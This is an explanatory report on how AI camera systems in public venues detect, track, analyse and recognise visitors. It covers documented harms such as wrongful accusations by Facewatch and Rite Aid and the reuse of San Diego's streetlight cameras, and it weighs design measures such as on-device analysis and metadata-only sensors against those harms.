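# Privacy risks of AI camera monitoring in public venues, and the design measures meant to limit them

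## How AI cameras in public venues turn images into data

Shops, parks, stadiums, shopping centres and railway stations have had security cameras for decades, but for most of that time somebody had to watch the footage to learn anything from it. Computer-vision software, which finds and labels things in pictures, now does much of that work. It can count the people in view, estimate their ages, follow them across a floor, flag a movement as suspicious or check a face against a list of known faces. Operators buy it to deter theft, plan staffing, sell advertising and find out how people use a place.

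Visitors can rarely tell these uses apart, because a camera above a shop door looks the same whether it counts people or compares faces. The risk to visitors depends on what the software computes, who receives the result and how long they keep it.

### One visitor at one doorway

When a woman walks into a supermarket, the camera over the door captures perhaps fifteen frames a second. Each frame is a raw image that shows everything in view, such as her face, her child, her walking stick and the man behind her. A computer, which may be far away, then analyses the frames. Monitoring systems usually send raw video or single frames to a cloud service, according to *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026). The paper presents an alternative that analyses images on the device itself, using a cheap single-board computer.

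In the next step, detection, a neural network (a program that learns its task from labelled examples) scans the frame and returns a list of rectangles, each with a label and a confidence value, such as "person, 0.94". The software ignores any rectangle whose confidence is below a chosen cut-off. Some detectors find whole bodies and others find faces. Face detection locates a face in the picture but does not identify whose it is.

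The detector processes each frame separately, so if the woman stops in the doorway for ten seconds, she produces 150 detections. Tracking software links them. It predicts where each rectangle will be in the next frame, matches that prediction to the closest new rectangle, often checks that the clothing looks similar, and gives the linked detections a temporary number, say 217. The number expires when she walks out of view. If she passes the same camera again on her way out, she will normally get a new number, and a simple counter will count her as a second person.

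To follow her from the door to the tills, the system also needs a description of her that it can use across cameras, such as a face template or a numerical summary of her clothes and build, to link 217 at the door with 88 at the tills. This is a form of re-identification. *Head Count* (2026), a paper on crowd monitoring, distinguishes footfall, the number of people a camera detects at one spot in a given period, from crowd flow, the number who appear at several spots. Only crowd flow requires linking one sighting to another, and the paper identifies that step as the source of the significant privacy risk.

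Once the software has a track, it can produce four kinds of output, and one camera may produce several of them.

A count is the simplest. The software adds one when track 217 crosses an imaginary line at the threshold of the shop.

Trait estimates come from facial analysis, in which another network takes the part of the frame containing the woman's face and returns something like "female, 35 to 44, neutral expression". These are guesses from her appearance, and any guess about her mood is based on her expression, which may have little to do with how she feels.

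A behaviour flag concerns what she does. Some flags follow a simple rule, such as an alert when any track stays beside the spirits shelf for more than three minutes. Others use body pose. The software estimates the positions of her shoulders, elbows and wrists and compares their movement with examples of someone slipping goods into a bag. Staff then receive a clip or a message. In the on-device prototype just mentioned, the computer discards each frame straight after detection, and a language model writes the alert using only the labels and the type of event.

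The last output is a face template that the software compares with a watchlist. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide from Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), explains that the system collects a digital image of the face, extracts its distinct features into a template, and compares that template with one or more it already holds. In practice, the software crops the face, rotates it so that the eyes are level, and feeds it to a neural network that returns the template as a list of numbers, usually several hundred.

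Current face recognition systems convert a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, most of which correspond to no feature that a person could name. Nobody chooses what the numbers measure. During training, the network adjusts until two photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. Newspapers tend to describe the numbers as measurements of the face, which is helpful but slightly inaccurate. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026), for example, describes a building in downtown Spokane, in the US state of Washington, where cameras scan everyone who walks in and convert the distance between the eyes, the width of the lips and the tilt of the brow into a "unique string of code". In practice, two photographs of the same woman taken a minute apart give slightly different lists, so the software cannot look for an identical entry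 and has to test whether two lists are similar enough to count as a match.

### Similarity scores and thresholds

Real templates are too long to print, so imagine one with four numbers. The watchlist holds the template of a man whom the shop has barred: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. A visitor arrives whose template is 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1. The software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

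0.35 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.90

That total is the similarity score. Software scales templates so that two identical lists score 1. Another visitor, with the template 0.7, 0.5, −0.5, 0.1, scores 0.35 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.40. The score measures how close two templates are, not the probability of a match, so a score of 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance that the visitor is the barred man.

The threshold is the score at which the system raises an alert. With a threshold of 0.60, staff are alerted to the visitor who scored 0.90 but not the one who scored 0.40. If a stranger who resembles the barred man scores 0.70, and the barred man himself scores 0.65 because he is wearing a cap in poor light, both trigger an alert, and the stranger's is false. Raising the threshold to 0.80 avoids the false alert but misses the barred man. No threshold gets both right, because the stranger has the higher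 score. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing how many false alerts to accept in exchange for fewer missed matches.

A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the software compares each visitor with every entry. If a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold against any single entry, the chance against 10,000 entries is about one in a hundred. A shop with 2,000 such visitors a day would get about twenty false alerts.

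An accuracy figure is hard to interpret on its own. Sainsbury's (2026), in *We must put safety first in our stores*, gives an accuracy rate of 99.98% for the facial recognition that the British supermarket chain buys from Facewatch, but not the denominator. If the figure refers to every face scanned, a shop with 10,000 visitors a day should expect two errors a day. If it refers to alerts, about 11 were wrong out of the 55,462 that Facewatch sent to retailers in May 2026 (Biometric Update, *Sainsbury's triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*). In either case, the match threshold is unknown. Sainsbury's adds that trained staff review every alert before acting on it, which should catch some errors, though staff can also approach the wrong person.

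### Detection, analysis and recognition

Operators' statements about their cameras often depend on the difference between three similar-sounding terms. Face detection finds a face in an image, facial analysis estimates traits from the face, and facial recognition compares it with stored faces to find out whether it belongs to a known person. A shopping centre can therefore truthfully deny that it uses facial recognition while its screens estimate the age, gender and mood of everyone who walks past.

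Face recognition has two forms. Verification compares a face with one stored template, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares a face with many templates, as when a shop checks people at its door against a watchlist. The phone's owner enrolled her own face, but most people entering the shop never enrolled theirs, and the system still has to make a template of each face to check it against the watchlist.

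### Raw images, derived data and the law

A raw image records things that nobody set out to collect, such as a headscarf, a wheelchair or who is holding whose hand. Derived data is narrower, but it ranges from a visitor count, such as 412 people between noon and one, to a face template. An operator who promises to keep no images may still keep templates, which are designed to identify people. An attacker can sometimes rebuild a likeness of the face from a template.

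The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the United Kingdom kept almost unchanged after leaving the EU, defines personal data as any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, even if it doesn't include a name. Biometric data is personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their identification. A photograph of a queue is personal data if somebody in it is recognisable. It becomes biometric data when software turns the faces into templates, and the regulation then prohibits using it to identify people unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

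Australian law reaches a similar result in a different way. The OAIC treats templates, and facial images that an operator uses for automated identification, as "sensitive information", which has stronger protection. It also holds that a system has collected a face even if it keeps the face only in a computer's working memory and discards it at once. In Washington state, by contrast, the Spokesman-Review describes facial recognition as "virtually unregulated".

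### Where these systems run now

The British supermarket chain Sainsbury's has expanded its use of facial recognition quickly. It began with two stores in September 2025 and announced five more in January 2026. By 6 July it had more than 55 and was aiming for 200 by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). The company justifies the expansion with its trial, in which it says theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% and 92% of offenders did not return. Its announcement mentions no comparison stores, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the cameras caused.

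Sainsbury's uses Facewatch, a live facial recognition system. It scans faces at the door in more than 100 UK shops and alerts staff when someone on the watchlist comes in (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*). According to Biometric Update, the watchlist includes people whom other retailers in the network suspect, so an accusation in one chain can trigger an alert in another. Budgens, Sports Direct, B&M and Home Bargains also use the system (Retail Systems, *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition rollout to 200 supermarkets*).

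Tesco, the largest British grocer, started a trial in 40 stores in January 2026 with Auror, a New Zealand company whose platform retailers use to report and track crime. According to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury's rolls out Facewatch LFR, Tesco gets retrospective with Auror*, stores collect camera footage of thefts and serious incidents, and trained staff at a central security hub review it and can run facial recognition on still images to identify a suspect. Auror's announcement calls this "non-live" and says that the stills "may be analysed retrospectively" as part of an investigation. On 30 November 2026, Jucan (2026) reported in *Unul dintre cele mai mari lanțuri de supermarketuri din lume*, for the Romanian news site HotNews, that Tesco would extend the crime-reporting software to all of its 3,000 stores. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, in *Tesco to use non-live facial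 recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026), gives the same number for the recognition tool and opposes the plan as a form of privatised policing.

The difference between the two supermarkets matters for privacy because live recognition makes a template of every person who walks in, while the non-live kind, as Tesco described it for the trial, concerns people whom staff pick out of footage of an incident. But non-live recognition depends on stored raw images, which live recognition can in principle do without. The technical difference may also be temporary, because Auror itself launched a live tool in British stores in July 2026. Tarre (2026), in *Auror launches facial recognition tool in UK stores*, notes that each retailer using the tool controls its own watchlist.

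Facial analysis is used mainly in advertising. Screens in Australian shopping centres, supermarkets, petrol stations, off-licences and gyms carry cameras whose software estimates the demographics and mood of the people in front of them, then combines this with time and location to choose and sell advertisements. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports more than 1,200 such screens in the advertising company VMO's network and more than 1,650 across 42 Westfield shopping centres. VMO also describes combining facial analytics with gym membership and petrol-station transaction data to predict audiences. None of the operators or software suppliers answered the magazine's questions. Even if they delete the faces after processing, the law may still treat them as having collected the faces, and the argument for this is stronger if somebody could link the results back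 to individuals.

The same magazine found that suppliers to a shopping centre in Western Sydney advertise a system that can also "recognise and track known associates of repeat offenders". This goes beyond the usual watchlist, because a visitor may attract attention for associating with a repeat offender.

Parks and transport hubs mostly want numbers on how people use them. Managers of public spaces are turning to new tools for this, and City Parks Alliance's *Parks and Technology Report* (2026) records that they increasingly have questions about efficacy, ethics and privacy. Kitchener, Ontario, put camera sensors at the main entrances and busiest spots of its Victoria Park to inform a ten-year plan. The City of Kitchener's *New innovative technology helps guide the future of Victoria Park* states that the sensors sort passers-by into adults, children, wheelchairs, strollers, bicycles, dogs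 and several other classes, and record speed and direction. A built-in computer processes the video as it arrives and then discards it. The city also states that the sensors capture no identifying information, but this is imprecise, because the cameras do film visitors and their privacy depends on discarding the footage. CTV News reported that the project raised questions about whether cameras were the best way to collect the data.

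At Fukui Station, a bullet-train stop in Japan, a camera beside the east entrance has fed an open data set since December 2024. *Forecasting Visitor Demand from Open AI-Camera Counts and Weather* (Khanzada, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the camera runs its person detector on the device, so that only counts leave it. The median day brings 8,343 detections. At a coastal site with a similar camera, the system registered about five detections for every visitor in the official statistics (3.3 million against 651,000), so the researchers treat the counts as an index of activity rather than a number of people. The cameras also estimate age and gender for 3 to 4% of detections. The study does not use these estimates, but they show that a "people counter" can also collect data on personal characteristics.

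### The design measures

Designers use five measures to limit the harm these systems can do. On-device analysis runs the software in the camera or in a computer beside it, so raw images need not go anywhere else. Deletion removes raw images, and the templates of people who match nobody on the watchlist, soon after the software uses them. Keeping only derived data means storing counts, body poses or movement records instead of recognisable pictures. Notices tell visitors that the cameras are there, what the software does and whom to ask about it. Consent lets visitors agree or refuse before the system processes their faces.

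## What this monitoring can do to visitors

Documented cases of harm from camera monitoring lean towards the harms that people notice. A man ordered out of a supermarket by staff can complain, ask for the footage and talk to a newspaper. A woman whom an advertising screen has classified as bored and about 40 will probably never find out. A shortage of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that a harm is rare.

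### Being identified without knowing it

Nobody can see a watchlist comparison happen, so a visitor learns about the system only if the operator tells her or the system raises an alert about her.

The American drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took the company to court, alleging that it never informed customers about the system and told employees not to reveal it to them or the media. If so, customers had no chance to avoid the cameras or object to them for eight years. WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* reports that Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations. The company settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

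Rite Aid secretly used facial recognition disproportionately in areas where White people were not the largest group. About 80% of its stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas, according to figures from the FTC's complaint quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. EFF also argues that scanning everyone who enters treats every customer as a suspect, and that this would be wrong even with perfect software.

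### Being linked across visits and branches

A system that keeps a template of someone can recognise them on their next visit, and Facewatch's shared watchlist makes this possible in other retailers' shops too. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, called the watchlist a "key element" of the service in a 2023 letter quoted in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026).

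SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a self-published essay, uses a complaint that a law firm wrote for Big Brother Watch in 2022 to describe how a Facewatch entry spreads. A shop worker uploads a report with a date, a photograph, a name if known and a short summary of what the person allegedly did. Facewatch then shares the entry with subscribing shops within a certain distance, which the complaint put at eight miles in London (an area of about 200 square miles) and 46 miles in very rural areas (more than 6,600 square miles). Most of these shops have never seen the person. Facewatch may have changed these distances since. In 2022 it said it had cut the time it keeps repeat offenders' images from two years to one.

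Watchlist products are designed to link sightings of the people listed, so no further proof of linking is needed for them. For other visitors, the concern is mostly about what the technology could do. VMO combined face data with customer records, but this is much weaker evidence than a documented case of an operator tracking an ordinary shopper between branches and harming her as a result.

### Having age, mood or health guessed

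The Australian advertising screens and Kitchener's park sensors show that the practice is easy to document. Cameras can reveal health information without a special detector, because software can be trained to recognize a walking frame, a limp or a visible pregnancy in the raw image.

Harm to a particular person is much harder to show. A wrong guess about age does a shopper very little harm if it only changes which advertisement she sees. A wrong guess matters more if staff act on it, for instance by following a man whose face the software has labelled angry. A correct guess can also hurt someone, for instance if a screen shows a weight-loss advertisement to a woman in a queue and the people beside her can tell how the software classified her body. These examples are plausible but hypothetical, and the case against trait guessing still rests mostly on argument rather than documented harm.

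### Reuse for a new purpose

San Diego bought its streetlight cameras as part of a project to save electricity. According to Voice of San Diego, a local news site, the city's Environmental Services Department asked the council in December 2016 to approve new lighting controls and sensors, which would also supply data on traffic and parking. General Electric would lend the city $30 million for the project, to be repaid over 13 years from energy savings. Council members mostly asked about the interest rate and maintenance. One page in their packet listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" beside "Parking", but nobody asked about it. Councilman Chris Cate remembered city staff assuring him that the police could not access the raw video.

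About 3,000 streetlights in San Diego got cameras. According to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego police ramp up use of streetlamp cameras to crack cases* (2019), in the summer of 2018 detectives looking for footage of a downtown killing noticed a camera built into a streetlamp. City data obtained by NBC San Diego show that police used streetlight footage 175 times between August 2018 and October 2019. The police department did not publish rules for its own access until March 2019. Cate and another councilman who had voted for the lights learned of the police use when a reporter called them.

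The city's privacy protections did not stop the footage from being reused. A separate company stored the raw video and logged who asked for it, the footage was automatically deleted after five days, and the cameras could not recognise faces or read number plates. But five days was long enough for a detective to request a recording, and the city was free to agree.

Some of the new uses were valuable. The cameras filmed a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a fleeing man, and prosecutors used the footage to convict him, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a *San Diego Union-Tribune* article that the immigrant-rights group PANA reposted. But residents had agreed to a traffic project, and the city switched off the whole system in 2020 after protests.

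San Diego's streetlight camera programme returned in 2023 with a stated purpose. The council authorised the police to use cameras and number-plate readers on 500 streetlights, keeping footage for 15 days and plate data for 30 (Axios, *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*, 2023). This time the trouble was that an error in software from the supplier, Flock, had let other Californian agencies search the city's data (Axios, *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*, 2025). On 16 November 2026 the council voted 7–0 to suspend the plate readers and 5–2 to reject the policy governing the streetlight cameras (Balc, *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*, 2026).

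Shops and stations have more quietly put their monitoring to new uses. London Underground unblurred faces in trial footage to pursue suspected fare dodgers. In October 2026 Facewatch began testing a service that assembles shops' incident reports, footage and witness statements into case files for the police. According to SmarterArticles, Facewatch declined to say which forces receive them. Reuse is among the best-documented harms, at least where public bodies are involved, because their contracts and votes leave records.

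### Wrongful accusation

An innocent visitor can be accused because the software matched the wrong face, someone put a false entry on the watchlist, or staff approached the wrong person. Public debate about accuracy deals almost entirely with wrong matches, which make up a larger share of alerts than a small error rate suggests.

#### Why a small error rate can produce mostly wrong alerts

Suppose a shop has 5,000 visitors a day, and its software checks each face once against the whole watchlist. If the software wrongly matches one innocent visitor in every 10,000 checks, it will produce one false alert every two days on average. How far staff should trust an alert depends on how often people on the watchlist actually come in.

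Suppose that two of them visit every day and the software recognises 90% of them. It raises 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 correct alerts a day, and the share of alerts that are wrong is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.8) = 0.22

or about one in five. Now suppose that a listed person visits only once every ten days. The correct alerts fall to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 a day, and the share that are wrong becomes

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.09) = 0.85

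Both shops use the same software, and both operators could truthfully advertise that it clears 99.99% of innocent visitors. Yet about 85% of the people it flags in the second shop are innocent. This is the base-rate effect, in which wrong matches can outnumber correct ones, even at a low error rate, when the thing a test looks for is rare. Even if the software made a tenth as many wrong matches and still recognised 90% of listed people, 36% of the second shop's alerts would be wrong.

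Staff who compare a visitor's photograph with the one on the watchlist before acting have a hard job, because the strangers the software flags all look like someone on the list.

Behaviour detection has the same problem, and its targets are vaguer than a face. For the Paris 2024 Olympics, France passed a law that let the police and transport operators try software that flagged set events, such as an abandoned bag, a dangerously dense crowd or a person in a closed area. The law ruled out facial recognition. The official evaluation committee, which reported in early 2025, found that performance varied with the event, the place and the position of the camera. The software did fairly well at spotting people in closed areas and poorly at spotting abandoned objects. This makes sense, because the boundary of a closed area is easy to define, while a bag beside a bench may or may not have an owner.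 The trial tested events of these kinds, so it provides little evidence about software meant to recognise a shoplifter's movements.

#### The British cases

In April 2025, staff at a B&M discount store in Cardiff called Byron Long, 66, a thief in front of other customers and told him to leave. The Facewatch entry listed him as having stolen £75 of goods on an earlier visit. He had in fact bought cat treats for £7, and the shop's footage showed him paying. B&M apologised and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. Shipton quotes Facewatch as saying that authorised users submit the incident data and must confirm that it is accurate, and that the company had suspended the user responsible.

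At a Home Bargains in Chester, staff told Ian Clayton, 67, to leave after a facial recognition system linked him to a theft. Facewatch then sent him a photograph and alleged that he had hidden items in a bag. The company later accepted that he should never have been on the system and deleted his details (Donaldson, 2026, *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him*).

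Sainsbury's stores using facial recognition wrongly ejected at least two shoppers in 2026. Staff at the Elephant and Castle branch in London removed Warren Rajah, 42, although the alert concerned someone else. He had to send Facewatch his passport and a headshot to establish that he was not on the watchlist. In August, the Dulwich store turned away Matt Arnold at the self-service tills over an alleged incident earlier that week. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports that he received a £150 voucher and that the company suspended the cameras there while it investigated.

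Each time, the companies have blamed human error rather than the software. Facewatch called the Elephant and Castle incident "human error" in Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated*, and Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* attributes the Cardiff case to a failure of watchlist management rather than a false match.

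That defence is probably right, but it covers only the matching step. The cameras in Cardiff did recognise Long, but he had done nothing wrong. He would presumably count as a success in Facewatch's 99.98% accuracy figure. Without the shared list, a careless report could not have reached other shops, and without an alert the staff at Elephant and Castle would have had no reason to approach anybody. The checks on entries also look weak. Donaldson writes that moderators assess footage and witness accounts before they flag a person to shops, yet the footage that cleared Long already existed when he was added to the list.

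Nobody has published a good estimate of how often people are wrongly flagged. Big Brother Watch reported in *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) that 21 wrongly flagged people had contacted it over a year. That is tiny beside the tens of thousands of alerts Facewatch sends in a month, but it includes only people who had heard of the group and contacted it. The same page reports a former security guard's claim that shops had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons". If that is true, better face matching would not protect those people.

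The ICO told Facewatch in 2022 that it had breached data protection law on several counts, including fairness, its purposes for using data and how long it kept the data. The regulator closed the matter in 2023 without a penalty after the company gave assurances, but warned that further incidents could lead to enforcement. It is now seeking information from B&M and Facewatch about Long. According to Biometric Update's *Privacy regulators weigh in as retailers turn to FRT to fight shoplifting*, the ICO accepts that retailers can have a legitimate interest in using facial recognition against crime. How much crime the technology prevents is disputed, and privacy advocates in New Zealand have questioned the results the supermarket chain Foodstuffs reported from its trial.

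#### Rite Aid

The British companies can say that their software matched faces correctly, but the FTC alleges that Rite Aid's often did not. The company told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, many of them enrolled using blurry camera stills, phone pictures and news stories. Over five days, the system raised more than 900 alerts for a single photograph in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle.

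In May 2020, Rite Aid staff in the Bronx uploaded a photograph that produced more than 1,000 alerts over the next few months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. According to the FTC, these made up nearly 5% of all alerts in the period, which implies a total of more than 20,000. A map of the alerts would have shown that something was wrong, but the FTC says Rite Aid kept no accurate record of their outcomes. Its first supplier had expressly refused to vouch for the software's accuracy, and Rite Aid had not asked whether anyone had tested it.

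Most entries on the list were marked "Approach and Identify", which meant staff should ask the person to leave and call the police if they refused. Staff followed customers, searched them and turned some away before they could collect prescription medicines. According to the complaint, as reported by CBS News, a worker searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother missed work because the girl was so distraught. The FTC also found that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly White ones.

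The settlement barred Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If the company ever uses such a system again, the requirements include testing its accuracy beforehand and notifying people in writing when they are added to a list. The allegations describe an unusually careless operator, so they are a poor guide to how often a well-run system goes wrong, but they do show how long a badly run system can last when customers don't know it exists.

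### Leaks of biometric data

A leaked photograph of a visitor's face will go on matching her for years, because she can't change her face as she would a stolen password. Outabox, an Australian company, supplied clubs in New South Wales with kiosks that scanned visitors' faces as they came in. At the start of May 2024, an anonymous website claimed to hold more than a million records from the system and let anyone search it for names. WIRED magazine reported that the site listed the data as including face biometrics, scans of driving licences, signatures, addresses and records of club visits. The site's makers said they were developers whom Outabox had not paid. Police arrested a man in Sydney.

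The breach is well documented, though the description of its contents came largely from the people behind the website. It is less clear what criminals could do with the faces. They could use a licence scan for identity fraud immediately, but a face template is useful mainly to someone with compatible software. The danger from leaked templates is therefore still mostly theoretical, but the concern is serious because the people affected cannot replace their templates.

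The Outabox site's story also suggests that data can get out through the contractors who hold it, not only through hackers. According to the FTC, Rite Aid assessed the security of some suppliers it had rated "high risk" only by talking to them.

### Changed behaviour in public places

Many of these systems are meant to change visitors' behaviour by deterring wrongdoing. Sainsbury's counts it as a success that most offenders did not return. Monitoring does harm when people who have done nothing wrong also stay away, or avoid a protest, a clinic or a part of the park where they think a camera is analysing them.

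Some people who were falsely accused have described feeling anxious or afraid about shopping afterwards. Long has not been back to the Cardiff store and says he is now anxious whenever he shops. TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'* quotes another man, whom Home Bargains wrongly ordered out, as saying he "was scared to go into a shop". In San Diego, Homayra Yusufi of PANA said the cameras had caused fear in immigrant communities, though this is a campaigner's account and not a measurement.

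The claim that monitoring keeps the general public away rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. It is hard to test because cameras can't count the people who stay away. A convincing study would have to compare similar places with and without the software, and ask people why they avoided any of them.

### The harms against the design measures

The table gives the effect that each measure should have in principle. "Derived data only" means that the operator stores no raw images.

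| Harm | Evidence | On-device analysis | Deletion | Derived data only | Notices | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification without knowing it | Strong | No effect | No effect, since matching comes first | No effect if the data include templates | Helps those who read them in time | Prevents it, if refusal means no scan |
| Linking across visits and branches | Strong for listed people, mostly argued for others | Helps if templates stay on the device | Helps people who are not on the list | Helps with counts, not with templates | Informs only | Helps those who refuse |
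| Guesses about age, mood or health | Practice documented, harm mostly argued | No effect | No effect on a guess already used | No effect, since the guess is derived data | Informs only | Helps those who refuse |
| Reuse for a new purpose | Strong | Helps if raw images never leave | Helps, if it is fast enough | Helps in part | Makes a change easier to challenge | Helps if it covers one purpose only |
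| Wrongful accusation | Strong, but no reliable rate | No effect | May destroy footage that clears the person | May destroy footage that clears the person | Tells the person whom to contact | Helps only those who refuse |
| Leaks | Breaches documented, misuse of faces mostly argued | Fewer copies to steal | Less to steal | Helps in part, since templates can leak | No effect | No effect on stored data |
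| Changed behaviour | Documented after accusations, otherwise mostly argued | Helps only if visitors believe it | Helps only if visitors believe it | Helps only if visitors believe it | May reassure or deter | Helps if refusing costs nothing |

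## Analysing images on the device

Analysing images on the device limits how many places raw images reach and can therefore leak from. The number depends on which computer does the analysis.

### Four places to run the software

The software that detects the woman at the supermarket door can run inside the image sensor, the chip that turns light into a picture. Her picture can then stay on the chip while the rest of the camera receives only a result, such as "one person". In ordinary use nobody, including the shop's staff, can look at the picture, though somebody who can reprogram the sensor could change that.

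If the analysis runs in the camera but outside the image sensor, the sensor sends full frames to a processor in the same housing. Shop staff can see customers if the camera offers a live view, and so can the manufacturer if it keeps remote access for repairs. Many of these cameras also keep recordings, and anyone who steals the camera gets whatever is stored in it.

A server in the building is more powerful, and one machine can handle dozens of cameras, but the video has to cross the building's network to get there. Guards, IT staff, maintenance contractors and anyone who breaks into that network may be able to reach the video, though no outside company needs access. Qualcomm (2025), which makes chips for such systems, describes one that sits entirely on the customer's premises and can work without an internet connection. The same system sends back footage of incidents, so local analysis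 does not always keep images where they were recorded.

Cloud analysis sends the raw images to a data centre. The software supplier, its support staff and the company that rents out the computers may all be able to reach them, as may anybody who steals a password from one of those companies. The operator also has to pay for computing, storage and network capacity, so shops have reasons other than privacy to move the analysis on site.

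### The Raspberry Pi prototype

Gudrun Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues, at a university of applied sciences in Graz, Austria, built a prototype that analyses images in the camera. It is a good example because *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* describes every step. The prototype uses a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, with a camera and an accelerator, a chip that does only neural-network arithmetic.

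The camera delivers a frame, and the program crops it and shrinks it to 640 by 640 pixels. The accelerator runs a detector that can recognise 80 types of object, including people, backpacks and suitcases. For each object it detects, it returns a label, a confidence value and a rectangle marking the object's position. The program then releases the memory that held the frame and does not save the frame to disk.

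Next, ordinary code compares the labels with those from the previous frame. It reacts only when a person enters an empty scene, the last person leaves, the number of people changes, or an object appears or disappears. It then ignores further events of the same type and label for five seconds. For each event it reacts to, it writes a short text record with the time, event type, label and a description such as "1 person(s) entered the frame", and it does not pass on the rectangles.

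The record goes to Phi-3 Mini, a small language model that runs on the same board. It is instructed to describe only what is in the record, and it produces a sentence like "One individual has entered the monitored area." The design allows only that sentence onto the network.

Detection took 65 milliseconds a frame, which allowed 15.2 frames a second. Without the accelerator it took about two seconds. Elsewhere the paper gives 85 to 150 milliseconds for normal operation, or 7 to 12 frames a second, and the live demonstration ran at 13. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues do not explain the differences, but any of these speeds is fast enough to detect somebody walking in.

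The alerts are much slower, at about 43 seconds each, or at most about 84 an hour. The language model writes them in the background while the camera keeps detecting. At most two events can wait in the queue, and the program silently drops any that arrive when it is full. At a supermarket entrance, where the number of people in view may change every few seconds, most events would never reach a guard, so the prototype is better suited to a storeroom at night.

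For faster alerts, the researchers suggest replacing the language model with fixed text templates. A shop would probably lose little, since the record already contains everything the system knows. The model also occasionally adds plausible details that nothing in the record supports. Such a detail could lead a guard to accuse a visitor of something the camera never detected, and the frame that would have cleared her would no longer exist.

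### A boundary made of software

The researchers describe the boundary that keeps images on the device as "software-enforced", which is more accurate than their claim that it is "not possible to transmit pixel data". The program discards each frame before it sends anything, but the Raspberry Pi is a general-purpose computer that can connect to a network, and it holds each full frame in memory for a fraction of a second. An intruder, or an operator who changed his mind, would need only a few lines of code to save the frame before the program releases it.

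In the researchers' own demonstration, half of the screen shows live video of a teddy bear with a rectangle around it and a confidence score. A program can draw that rectangle only after detection has finished, so this set-up kept the frame past the step at which the design discards it. The picture probably went no further than the researchers' screen.

The program, as written, sends no images, and a hacker who stole its log of alerts would get only sentences. But that holds for one version of the code, and people in front of the camera cannot tell which version is running. An inspector would have to examine the device and its network traffic to find out.

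### Sensors that output only metadata

A stronger measure would keep the picture on the chip that captured it. Sony (2020) announced the IMX500, an image sensor with one layer that captures light and another that runs a neural network. It can output the results of the analysis, which Sony calls metadata, instead of a picture. Sony reports that the sensor runs a small recognition network in 3.1 milliseconds.

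However, metadata-only output is a setting, and the customer can choose other formats, including the full image or a crop of one region. The customer can also replace the neural network, which Sony presents as an advantage. A shop could use one type of camera to count visitors at the entrance and to map where they gather, and could later change the mapping camera into one that identifies consumer behaviour. The camera would then monitor visitors for a new purpose but look the same to them.

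The prototype from Graz contains this sensor, but Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues did not use its built-in analysis because the separate accelerator was more powerful. They sent full frames to the Raspberry Pi instead. Raspberry Pi's standard software for the camera returns the picture together with the results of the analysis. Pictures may therefore leave the sensor even when a shop says it uses a "metadata sensor".

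*Machine Learning Sensors* (2022), by researchers at Stanford and Harvard, proposes a stricter design in which hardware would separate the camera and its neural network from the rest of the device. This separate module would pass on only a simple reading, much as a thermometer passes on a temperature. New software on the main computer could not retrieve images if the connection were unable to carry them.

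A follow-up, *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (2023), gives the example of an open-source sensor that detects whether a person is present. Its privacy label, modelled on those for internet-connected devices, states that the camera collects data continuously but neither stores it nor sends it off the device. The sensor has no security mechanisms because its processor is too weak for them, so its privacy depends on its limited ability to communicate. That seems reasonable for a device that only detects presence, but the sensor would not suit a shop that wants to investigate thefts, because it keeps no footage.

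### Sending features instead of pictures

Many useful networks are too large to run on a camera. One compromise, called split inference, runs the first layers of the network on the camera and the rest on a server. The camera sends the server features, which are lists of numbers that the early layers compute from the picture. The privacy risk comes from anyone who intercepts the features and from the company that runs the server. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) notes that people often regard split inference as private because the picture stays on the camera. Security researchers call the company running the server "honest but curious" if it does its job correctly but also tries to see what it was not meant to see.

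In the standard attack, the attacker runs their own photographs through the camera's part of the network and records the features it produces. The attacker then trains a second network on these pairs to reconstruct photographs from features, and can apply it to a stranger's features. The supplier of the camera's software is well placed to do this because it already has the camera's part of the network.

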